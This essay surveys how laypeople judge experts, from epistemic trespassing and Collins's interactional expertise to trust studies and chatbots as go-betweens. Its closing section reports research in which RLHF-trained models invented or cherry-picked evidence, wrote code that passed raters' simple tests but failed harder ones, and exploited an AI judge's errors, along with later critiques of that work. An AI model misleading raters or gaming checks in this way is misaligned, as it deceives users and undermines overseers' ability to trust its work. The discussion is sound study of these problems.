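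Satta argues that laypeople can often recognize serious trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record, and that the jurors had what they needed to do so here. It does not take a medical degree to see that bones are not viruses. But the prosecution had a third witness, a physician who did specialize in infectious diseases, and he put the chance of transmission at "low but certainly not zero". Jurors who ignored the psychologist and the surgeon would still have had to choose between him and the virologist. (Satta suspects that he was trespassing slightly too, since nothing in the record showed that he had done research on HIV, but a juror could easily have missed this.)

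### Who owns a question?

It is harder to tell whether experts are speaking outside their field when nobody agrees which field a question belongs to. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists, economists and political scientists all claimed to be well placed to advise on lockdowns. Levy points out that someone who understands how viruses evolve will usually be unable to say whether a lockdown does more good than harm. An economist who can estimate a lockdown's cost to businesses may know little about how many infections it would prevent.

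Suppose a health expert and an economist are each asked for an overall verdict, which is right only if the estimates of both the health benefits and the economic costs are right. If each has a 90% chance of being right about their own half and a 60% chance of being right about the other, and these chances are independent, either expert alone will reach the right verdict 54% of the time. If each estimates only their own half, the combined verdict will be right 81% of the time. A novice should therefore ask each expert only about their own half.

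The effects of a lockdown can't be divided cleanly between epidemiologists and economists. Using mobile phone data from 2020, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson estimated that visits to American businesses fell by 60 percentage points early in the pandemic, and that legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points because most people were staying at home anyway. If that is right, it lowers the estimated economic cost of a lockdown, but it probably lowers the estimated health benefit too, so epidemiologists need the economists' finding. Even with perfect estimates, neither field can settle how many lost jobs are worth accepting to prevent a death.

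*Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, reports a worry that the public can't judge when a scientist has left their area of expertise. Yet the scientists themselves found it hard to say where one area ends and another begins. Some thought their training let them speak about neighbouring fields with more authority than a layperson, though less than a specialist.

Accusing experts of trespassing outside their field can be a tactic in a dispute. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, an article about Canadian trials of breast cancer screening, objects that kidney specialists chaired the panels that wrote the country's screening guidelines in 2011 and 2018, and that the panels included no radiologists or breast surgeons. This would matter more if the question were how to read a mammogram, but whether screening saves lives is also a question about how to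 interpret trials, which a kidney specialist may know how to do. Radiologists also have a financial interest in screening, since they earn money from it.

Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne never really addresses who gets to assign a field to a group of people. The title also suggests that those occupying a field may have no right to it. For example, a novice who always trusted a field's occupants would have believed phrenologists about skulls.

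### Systems that answer in every field

People's abilities go together in fairly predictable ways. A surgeon has had to pass exams in anatomy and pharmacology, so a patient can make a reasonable guess about what else the surgeon knows. AI systems' abilities are harder to predict. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two months later, Alek Safar published ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, on which people were right 89.1% of the time and the best AI model 13.3%. A user who judged the systems as they would judge a person would not have expected such a low score. Newer models may have closed this gap.

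An AI system also gives few signs that a question is beyond its competence. A person speaking outside their field often hesitates or misuses a technical term, but a chatbot can write like a lawyer about law and like an engineer about bridges, whether or not what it writes is true.

In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, which measures this unevenness with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six broad fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and scores nothing for declining to answer. Only three of the models tested scored above zero; the rest gave more wrong answers than right ones. Models from three different companies led in the six fields, so a chatbot chosen for its record in programming may be the wrong one for a question about medicine.

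Unevenness would matter less if language models declined the questions they were likely to get wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its own models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by correct answers would put the older model slightly ahead, but 46% of the answers the newer one gave were right, compared with 24% for the older one. OpenAI blames tests that give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, because they reward models for guessing, as they would students.

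Better reasoning does not necessarily solve this problem. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models questions they should have declined to answer, such as questions that left out necessary information or rested on a false premise. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at declining, on average, even in mathematics and science. All these figures come from models that are now at least a year old, so they are better evidence that ability does not guarantee candour than of how current systems behave.

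Mars describes two ways an unsuitable specialist can end up answering a question in systems that pass each question to one of several specialized components. The system may choose the wrong specialist because the question looks like a different kind of question, or it may have no suitable specialist and use an unsuitable one. The answer can be fluent and confident in both cases. Mars suggests sending a question to several specialists and treating disagreement as a warning. This would catch some mistakes, but not those the specialists share.

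Gerken's guideline seems sensible for chatbots, but a disclaimer is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If every answer carries the same warning, users can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. They also can't easily find out for themselves where a chatbot becomes unreliable, because they can check its answers only in fields they know. A nurse who finds a chatbot excellent on nursing has learned very little about whether to trust it on tenancy law.

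## Can outsiders learn to judge a field they do not practise?

A nurse could learn to check a chatbot's answers about tenancy law by training as a lawyer, but Goldman assumes that novices have no time for that. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a possible alternative in a 2002 paper and their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*. They argue that someone who spends long enough talking with the people in a field can learn to make sound judgements about it without being able to do its work.

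Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, describes expertise as fluency in a group's ways of talking and acting. People gain it by living among the group's members, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which can't be fully put into words. The group's beliefs don't have to be true, so someone can be an expert in astrology just as in astronomy, though Goldman's truth-based definition would exclude the astrologer. Collins and Evans still think expertise is more than reputation, since someone who knows no Spanish can't hold a conversation in it, whatever other people believe.

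### Reading and talking

Collins and Evans arrange knowledge of a specialist field on a ladder with five rungs:

- "beer-mat knowledge", or facts that people pick up casually and can repeat in a quiz;
- popular understanding, from magazines, books and documentaries;
- primary source knowledge, from reading the specialists' own papers;
- interactional expertise, which is fluency in the specialists' spoken language and judgements without the ability to do their work;
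- contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work.

The biggest step is from the third rung to the fourth. Anyone with a good education and access to a library can reach the first three, but the last two require tacit knowledge that people get only from specialists, mostly in conversation. For example, a reader usually can't tell from a published paper how seriously specialists take it.

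Collins learned this from gravitational-wave physicists, who try to detect tiny ripples in space. One of them, Joseph Weber, claimed around 1970 to have found these waves. Few colleagues still believed him by 1996, when he published a paper linking his old signals to bursts of gamma rays. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls asking physicists about the paper and discovering that he was the only one who had read it. Yet it still looked respectable enough in 2015 to pass the automatic screening of the physicists' main online archive.

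In a later survey, Collins sent physicists a professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors, and they declined to follow it up. Collins and Thorne (2026) list the reasons in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, including that the physicists had never heard of the author or the journal and that the journal's authors mostly cited one another. A novice could check some of this but would not know how much self-citation is too much, and Collins and Thorne wonder whether their own paper, which cites Collins often, would pass.

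Reading papers without knowing how specialists regard them can do serious harm. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, cited a large scientific literature on the dangers of the AIDS drug AZT, and his government held back drugs that could have protected babies from infection. The papers were real, but most AIDS specialists no longer took the case against the drug seriously. Specialists who ignore a paper may be wrong, and one physicist in Collins's survey mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. But a reader needs to know that specialists have ignored a paper before asking whether they were right to do so.

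### Ways of judging experts

Collins and Evans call the ability to judge experts meta-expertise. Two kinds require no knowledge of the field. The first is general social judgement, which people use to tell whether a politician sounds sincere, or to know that astronomers are better to ask about stars than astrologers. The second is local knowledge of the people involved. When fallout from Chernobyl reached sheep farms in north-west England in 1986, many farmers distrusted official reassurances because they lived near the Sellafield nuclear plant and remembered how officials had handled a fire there in 1957.

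The farmers had contributory expertise too, since they knew how sheep graze on the hills. Collins and Evans say in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) that it was the government's scientists who needed interactional expertise, to learn from the farmers.

The other kinds of meta-expertise require some technical understanding. A connoisseur, such as a wine critic who has never made wine, can judge a product from long experience of it. People can also judge "downward", as a chess master can judge a beginner's game. Collins and Evans think such judgement is reliable only in this direction, so it doesn't help a patient who knows less than both of her doctors. People can also carry expertise over from another field. *Trading Zones Revisited* (2017) gives the example of astrophysicists who joined the gravitational-wave community. They were expected to learn to talk with the specialists already there,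 unlike Pauling when he wrote about cancer.

Collins also lists qualities that the public might look for in an expert, but considers them less important than knowing which parts of society to trust on which subjects. This ranking makes sense for choosing between an astronomer and an astrologer, but it doesn't help a patient choose between two surgeons, whose track records may be the best evidence available.

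### Can a sociologist pass as a physicist?

Collins first studied gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he attended most of their conferences for about ten years. He could not do their calculations or build their equipment, but by the end of the 1990s he could talk physics with them. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors.

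Barish said that a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, because the same disturbance matters a hundred times less when the arms are a hundred times longer. Collins, drawing on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO physicist, asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up the laser light that the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling could add new noise, though only of a kind that engineers could remove. LIGO reached its planned sensitivity in 2005, so Barish seems to have been right. Collins had asked a good question, but he accepted that the decision belonged to Barish, who had to take responsibility for it.

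To test this kind of fluency, Collins and Evans use the imitation game, the parlour game behind the Turing test. A judge questions two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who pretends to. In a test reported in 2006, a physicist wrote seven questions about gravitational waves, and Collins, a sociologist, and a second physicist each answered them. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two chose Collins as the real physicist.

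This is good evidence that Collins understood a lot of physics, but the rules favoured him. They did not allow mathematical questions, the organizers edited out obvious differences in style, and the judges could not ask follow-up questions. The judges also compared him with only one physicist.

In 2015 Collins took a more elaborate test with eight new questions. Markers scored each answer from one to four, so totals could range from 8 to 32. The table shows the average totals.

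| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The last column shows that the two social scientists with no background in the subject gave everybody nearly the same mark, and Collins concludes that all experts look alike to the public. Two physicists from other specialties also marked the answers. One gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. The other gave all four groups between 17 and 19. The social scientists who knew Collins's work did better, which suggests that some acquaintance with a field might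 help, though two markers are too few to establish this.

The test also showed that Collins's knowledge was going out of date. He marked the physicists down for their answers on why a detector might go underground, because he thought the main reason was to escape the gravitational pull of moving air. Physicists had believed this ten years earlier, but now worried more about small ripples in the ground. He had also lost track of who was in the field. He saved emails from 45 physicists in the first two days after a promising signal appeared, but knew only 20 of them even roughly, so he often couldn't tell how seriously to take what they wrote.

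Other imitation games tested the idea that talk can replace experience. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that people who were well immersed in a group's language were indistinguishable from its full members. For example, colour-blind people, who had heard others talk about colour all their lives, could pass as people with normal colour vision. In a similar experiment, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, but sighted people passed as blind only 13% of the time. Blind people constantly talk with sighted people, but most sighted people rarely have conversations with anyone who is blind.

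Immersion probably explains much of this difference, but perhaps not all of it, because sighted judges wrote the questions in one half of the experiment and blind judges in the other. If the blind judges wrote more revealing questions, the sighted pretenders had a harder test.

Collins and Evans go further and suggest that someone with the most interactional expertise possible could match a practitioner in any test that involves only language. They call this a bold conjecture and admit that it is hard to test, because a person who fails may not have talked with practitioners enough. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more practical experience tended to understand a job better. Collins and Evans reply that these people have usually also talked more with practitioners, which is plausible but leaves the conjecture just as hard to test.

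### The wrong group, and too little time

Someone who spent ten years with astrologers could presumably pass as one, which would show that they understood astrologers but not that astrology works. A novice therefore has to know which group is worth joining before Collins and Evans's ladder of expertise is useful, and they rely on ordinary social judgement for that choice. Their account moves Goldman's problem to the choice of a group without solving it.

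An outsider who has learned physics by talking with physicists also doesn't provide an independent check on them. The outsider will tend to repeat what they think, so this agreement adds little to the evidence. Collins says he came to like both the physicists and their project. Such an outsider can still report accurately what specialists believe and how firmly, which is often what a novice most needs to find out.

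Outsiders often have too little time to learn a field. A juror has days to reach a verdict, and a patient may have a week to decide. But some laypeople with a great deal at stake have managed to learn enough. In the 1980s and 1990s, American AIDS activists learned enough about clinical trials to argue with researchers about how to run them. Collins and Evans attribute part of their success to interactional expertise, though Steven Epstein, the sociologist who studied the activists, thinks it mattered less than they do.

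However, high stakes alone do not make outsiders competent judges. Some parents became convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism because the symptoms appeared soon after the injection. They cared intensely and many read a great deal, but Collins and Evans deny that this qualified them to judge the cause, since the parents could not tell which papers the specialists took seriously.

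The threshold for interactional expertise is less clear. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) finds inconsistencies and unnecessary vagueness in the distinction. Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy proposed counting anyone who can interact interestingly and productively with specialists as an interactional expert. Collins and Evans object that anti-vaccine campaigners would also believe they met this standard. They suggest asking how long someone has spent talking with the core specialists, and whether that person can tell credible papers from others without an explanation. A novice can find out how long someone has spent with specialists, but would need the expertise in question to judge whether they can pick out credible papers.

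### Relying on a go-between

Most people could rely on someone who has already spent time learning about a field, such as a specialist science journalist. Collins and Evans think that high-level journalists can acquire interactional expertise. A good one can warn readers when nobody in a field believes a paper, which readers could not learn from the paper itself.

But many journalists are novices too. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, Time (2025) draws on his experience as a science reporter during the COVID pandemic to say that journalists often lack the competence to assess what experts tell them. Some media researchers find that reporters rely on their sources by default, often without checking their claims. Quoting an expert lets a reporter publish a claim and leave the expert to defend it. Collins and Evans think journalists reinforced the parents' mistake in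 the MMR dispute.

Readers also have to decide which journalist to trust. This is a little easier than choosing between scientists, because anyone can look up how long a reporter has covered a subject and whether the specialists they quoted were typical of their field. But a reporter who depends on friendly scientists for stories may be reluctant to report criticism of them.

### Are language models interactional experts?

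A layperson could use a language model as a go-between, since it can discuss almost any field fluently and at length. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that these models come much closer to human socialization than older AI systems, which followed rules that programmers had extracted from experts. But he thinks they lack the early upbringing in which children learn the difference between truth and lies. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One did not exist, two had altered titles of books by other people, and a fourth had a mistake in its title and the wrong date.

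Newer models make fewer mistakes of this sort, but Collins's main objection doesn't depend on them. Collins and Thorne argue that new scientific knowledge develops in conversation within small groups of specialists. Language models have no access to these conversations, so they learn what specialists think only after somebody has written it down. On this view, a model resembles someone with vast primary source knowledge, and it seems to get cleverer mainly because people have written more for it to learn from.

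To test this, Collins and Thorne gave language models a changed version of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch, which wins the car two times in three. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse, who might prefer a goat. In April 2025, all 20 models tested advised switching, and none considered that preference. All ten people whose answers the researchers analysed did consider it.

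The comparison was not quite fair. The researchers explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, who would naturally look for what had changed, but gave the models only the new version. They also excluded four of the 14 human replies, two because they lacked an explanation and two because they disputed the original solution. And the models' answer is correct if the contestant wants the car.

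Collins and Thorne conclude that language models fail on kinds of questions that nobody has written about. This is hard to reconcile with the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which nobody had found before. Collins and Thorne allow that machines can contribute to "hypernormal" science, where everyone agrees on the rules and progress consists of solving puzzles. Mathematics with a proof checker may be like this, but then their claim covers much less than all new questions and applies best to ones such as whether a new paper deserves attention.

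Other researchers think models do acquire tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can have it in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, which roughly requires a single internal state to explain a whole family of related responses. Collins could accept this, since tacit knowledge in his sense belongs to a community and people acquire it by taking part. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) offers a more practical challenge. Models put experts' tacit knowledge about responding to students' mistakes into words, and human novices then wrote their own responses. However, language models also scored the responses for usefulness and caring, so the results depend partly on how well they judge.

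A current model could probably pass Collins's 2006 imitation game, which required only short written answers and no mathematics. Collins can still deny that the model is an interactional expert, because he and Evans define interactional expertise by how people acquire it. They say that passing the game is not required, but their definition means that passing is not sufficient either. A novice needs to know whether the model's judgements are sound, however it came by them.

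Passing as an insider used to be better evidence because it was so hard for outsiders. Collins needed years among physicists to do it, during which he also learned whom they trusted and which papers they ignored. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, point out that AI now lets novices produce expert-level work. Suppose that 90% of insiders and 5% of outsiders can answer a set of written questions convincingly. If an examiner is initially 50% confident that someone is an insider, a pass should raise that confidence to about 95%. If half of the outsiders use a chatbot whose answers pass 90% of the time, it should rise only to about 65%.

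Chatbots also affect novices, even those who could never judge the content of an expert's answers. Orchard and Lodoen (2026), in *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking*, argue that chatbots' language carries signs of expertise that persuade users to trust them. Writing like a doctor was at least weak evidence of training when only educated people could do it.

An examiner could still ask about things that specialists know but haven't written down. Weber's 1996 paper would no longer be a good choice, because Collins has told its story so often that a model has probably learned it. A model is much less likely to have learned about a paper that physicists dismissed in conversation last week.

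## How do people in fact choose whom to believe?

Few people test an expert as carefully as Collins's examiners did. Goldman lists cues that a novice could use, but *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) points out that philosophers have mostly assumed that novices are competent and unbiased, and that nobody has directly studied how real novices choose experts. The nearest evidence is psychological research on how people judge what others tell them, which Hugo Mercier reviewed in 2020. People use cues close to Goldman's: whether a source has access to the facts, has been right before, has majority support and has a reason to be careful. But they also judge a message by whether it fits what they already believe, which can lead them to the wrong expert.

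### What children look for

In the classic experiment on children's trust, two people name familiar objects. One always names them correctly, while the other always gets them wrong, for instance by calling a ball a shoe. The two then give different names to an object the child has never seen. According to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, preschool children tend to accept the new name from the person who was right before. The children already know what a ball is, so they can check the answers about familiar objects and use that record to decide about a word they can't check. Goldman thinks novices can use track records in the same way.

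*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2019) pools the results of 88 experiments with children aged three to six. Children clearly preferred informants who knew more, and also preferred those with attractive social qualities. When one informant knew more and the other had better social qualities, three-year-olds did not prefer the one who knew more, but older children consistently did.

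Children also prefer speakers who tell them something informative. In an experiment in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, one character said only things that had to be true, while another made informative statements that the children couldn't check. By the age of five, children consistently preferred the second character. This is sensible, because someone who only states tautologies hasn't shown any knowledge. But it suggests that a speaker can gain trust by saying more, whether or not it is true.

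Children give more weight to a speaker's past accuracy than to the speaker's confidence. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers who knew only that one speaker was confident and the other hesitant sided with the confident one 58.8% of the time. That share fell to about 41% when the confident speaker had earlier been wrong and the hesitant one right.

### Competence and goodwill

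Adults judge experts on their honesty and goodwill as well as their knowledge. In *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) had 237 people read a blog post by an invented scientist who was testing a drug to improve thinking. The readers then rated him on pairs of opposites such as "competent–incompetent" and "honest–dishonest". The ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers labelled expertise, integrity and benevolence. A second sample of 345 people confirmed this pattern. The final questionnaire, the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, has 14 pairs.

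The three judgements partly overlap. Ratings of integrity and benevolence had a correlation of 0.63, and ratings of expertise and benevolence only 0.37, so a reader could think the scientist able without thinking he meant well. This distinction is useful to a novice, because an able expert may have reasons to mislead. These readers had only one post, a blurred photograph and the name of an institute to go on. The study shows that people form opinions about a stranger's honesty from very little evidence, but it does not show that those opinions are accurate.

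In 2025 Viktoria Cologna and colleagues published a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low. People were surer of scientists' ability than of their character: 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57% thought most of them were honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. These results count against the idea that the public has stopped trusting science, but a patient who trusts doctors in general still has to decide which of two doctors to believe.

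### Confident until proved wrong

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which students compared two invented financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Stone explained in a Wake Forest University press release (2001) that they also thought a more confident adviser knew more and had been right more often, even when this was false.

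This preference can lead people to trust the worse forecaster. Suppose two advisers pick the same stocks, of which 60% rise. The first gives each stock a 60% chance of rising, and the second, who knows nothing more about the stocks, gives each a 90% chance. Under the squared penalty that Huang used, the average penalty per stock is 0.24 for the first adviser and 0.33 for the second.

When people notice that someone was confident but wrong, they tend to judge that person more harshly than someone who was wrong but unsure. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people read testimony from two witnesses, one sure of everything and the other unsure about a minor detail. At first people found the sure witness more credible. After learning that both had been wrong about the detail, they found the unsure witness more credible. Young children may not make this distinction. In *Developmental shifts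 in children’s and adults’ use of informant accuracy and calibration*, Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) found that four-year-olds kept track of whether someone had been wrong, but only adults also considered whether that person had admitted to guessing.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, also found that confidence helped accurate advisers but that confident, inaccurate ones lost credibility. But when feedback was unavailable or costly, people went back to trusting confident advisers. A patient who meets a surgeon only once, before an operation, cannot easily get such feedback.

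According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems to warrant certainty. Advisers can also appear more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next. This is a reasonable sign to look for, since someone who is equally sure about everything probably isn't distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. But an adviser who knows this could vary their confidence for show.

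### When a subject seems easy

A clear explanation can make readers too confident in their own judgement. In 2012 Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave laypeople texts that argued for medical claims. When the texts were easy to understand, readers agreed with the claims more and relied more on their own judgement of them. In 2017 Scharrer's team found the same "easiness effect" with real articles. People who had read popular articles were more confident in their judgements, and less aware of how much they depended on experts, than people who had read articles for specialists.

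Some of this extra confidence is reasonable, because a reader who follows an argument can better assess it than one who doesn't. But popular articles are easy to read partly because their authors leave out rival studies and doubts about methods. A patient who reads a clear leaflet about an operation may think she can judge between her two doctors, even though the leaflet doesn't cover the point they disagree about.

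### Experts who agree with us

In 2011 Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested whether people's values affect whom they regard as an expert. They first measured the values of 1,500 Americans. Hierarchical individualists favour clear social ranks and think people should look after themselves, while egalitarian communitarians favour equality and shared responsibility. The researchers then invented three scientists with credentials that included elite degrees and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. One had written a book on climate change, one on nuclear waste and one on laws about carrying concealed guns. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read an extract that called the risk high or one that called it low, and kept each scientist's photograph and credentials the same in both cases.

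In a study by Kahan and colleagues, when a climate scientist said that the risk from climate change was high, 88% of egalitarian communitarians agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he said that the evidence was too weak to support that conclusion, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to see him as an expert. Kahan and colleagues use the term "cultural cognition" for people's tendency to judge evidence in ways that fit their group's values. If people count only those they agree with as experts, they will also think that most experts agree with them. In another part of the study, each group tended to think that scientific opinion was on its side.

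A rival explanation is that the participants were reasoning sensibly from different starting points. If a stranger with a physics degree says that the earth is flat, it is rational to trust the stranger less on physics. Suppose two people each think there is a 70% chance that a credentialed scientist is reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, and a 30% chance that he is right only 50% of the time. One thinks there is a 90% chance that climate risk is high, and the other thinks there is a 10% chance. After the scientist says the risk is high, the first person should be 79% confident that he is reliable, and the second only 46%. If they are then asked whether he is a trustworthy expert, yes or no, the first will say yes and the second no, so a moderate difference in confidence can look like a complete split.

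But the second person should also move towards the scientist's view, from 10% to 28%. Someone who doesn't move at all is giving the scientist's testimony too little weight. We can't tell from the ratings of expertise whether a person moved as he should or didn't move at all. The rational explanation also depends on where the 10% came from. If it came from earlier experts whom the person chose because they agreed with him, he may be in one of Nguyen's runaway echo chambers, even if each step seemed reasonable.

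### Examining one's own judgement

Someone whose values affect how they rate experts can apply all of Goldman's cues and still choose badly. Johnny Brennan therefore proposed in 2020 that novices should examine their own judgment as well as the experts. According to Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, he takes guidelines for applying the cues reliably from research on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

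Novices have to examine their judgement using that same faulty judgement, but an experiment that Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston published in 1984 suggests that this matters less if they follow a specific procedure. People with strong views on the death penalty read one study that supported it and one that opposed it. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not reduce their bias towards the study they agreed with. But the bias largely disappeared when the researchers told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had been the opposite.

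A patient who hopes to avoid surgery, and whose two doctors disagree about whether she needs it, could ask herself whether the doctor who advised against it would have impressed her as much if he had recommended it. Her opinion of him need not be the same in both cases, because an implausible conclusion is some evidence against the person who reaches it. This check can help her judge the two doctors more fairly, but it can't show her which one knows more.

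### What makes AI advice convincing

What people say about trusting AI may not predict what they do. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their minds about equally in response to both. Experiments are therefore more useful when they measure how advice affects people's decisions and confidence.

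Longer explanations seem to make people more confident in an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the explanations that accompanied a language model's answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that the 301 participants became more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. According to a UC Irvine press release (2025), people generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and explanations that conveyed its uncertainty could help.

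*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of an AI system's answer from that of its explanation. On difficult questions, people were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but left their accuracy essentially unchanged, at 48.8%. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If it did as well on these questions, people would have scored much higher by always accepting its answer. They trusted the AI too little and were too confident in their own final answers.

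An AI system's stated confidence also affects how sure people are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's and could stay there after the AI was gone. Telling people immediately whether each decision was correct weakened the effect, much as feedback did with human advisers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.8 out of 7 when the AI's advice was correct and 5.7 when it was wrong, a statistically detectable difference but too small to serve as a warning.

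*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust in answers they don't support well. The benefit presumably depends on whether people read the sources.

Declining to answer can be a sign of honesty, but users don't all respond to it the same way. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group received advice every time. The other learned that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and twice saw the message "No advice available." The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

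Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38.2% switched when the adviser always answered and 53.3% switched when it sometimes declined. Among everyone else, the shares were 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that self-rated experts found it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own opinion. But the AI declined at random, and the advice it did give was no better than the advice from the AI that always answered. A developer could therefore persuade more of these users with a system that only appears to know its limits.

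When a human expert uses AI, people may blame the expert for mistakes without giving the AI credit for catching them. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their courses with a simulated academic adviser. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but in some versions the adviser first made a mistake, which either the adviser or an AI assistant then corrected. Visible mistakes reduced trust in the adviser, but an AI correction did not raise trust in the AI. With only about 26 people in each of six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If the pattern is real, a doctor who lets patients see an AI correct her may lose their trust, even though the AI is a good safeguard.

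### What a model learns from people's choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns these habits into a training signal. Developers commonly give each answer a score and assume that a rater will prefer an answer with score *a* to one with score *b* with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>). They then fit the scores to raters' actual choices. Suppose that on hard medical questions raters choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 70% of the time, and the correct one of two equally long answers 55% of the time. Being longer then adds 0.85 to an answer's score, while being correct adds only 0.20. If the two effects add up, raters will prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one about 66% of the time, and training will reward the model more for length than for correctness.

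Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by letting people vote between two anonymous answers. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, which came second. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The version Meta had released to the public was ranked later and came 32nd.

Training a model on approval can make it sycophantic, and might also teach it to make its mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this second possibility in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then had people judge the answers within a few minutes. Training raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. In one version of the story task, raters accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the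 model's training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models invented evidence or chose it selectively, and wrote programs that passed the raters' simple tests but failed harder ones.

Many researchers cited this as a natural example of models learning to mislead people, but later work has weakened the evidence for that interpretation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the models had seen only the beginning of each story during training. For about 87% of the questions, the beginning didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The automatic grader that stood in for human raters during training hadn't seen any of the story. The models therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to give convincing answers instead.

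Chandna and colleagues then repeated one version of the experiment with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that the model was learning to fool the grader. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its scores rose. The original result may therefore have depended partly on the older model. They did not repeat the part with human raters, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

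Chandna and colleagues also published a reply from the original team, who say they deliberately withheld the stories from the grader because real raters don't have time to check long documents. This is a reasonable way to simulate a novice. But in training the model didn't know the answer either, whereas an expert usually does. The most relevant test for judging superhuman AI would pair a model that has read the whole story with a grader that hasn't, and neither team reports one. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment comes closer, because the model was more capable than its AI judge. It learned to exploit the judge's errors when it had no opponent.

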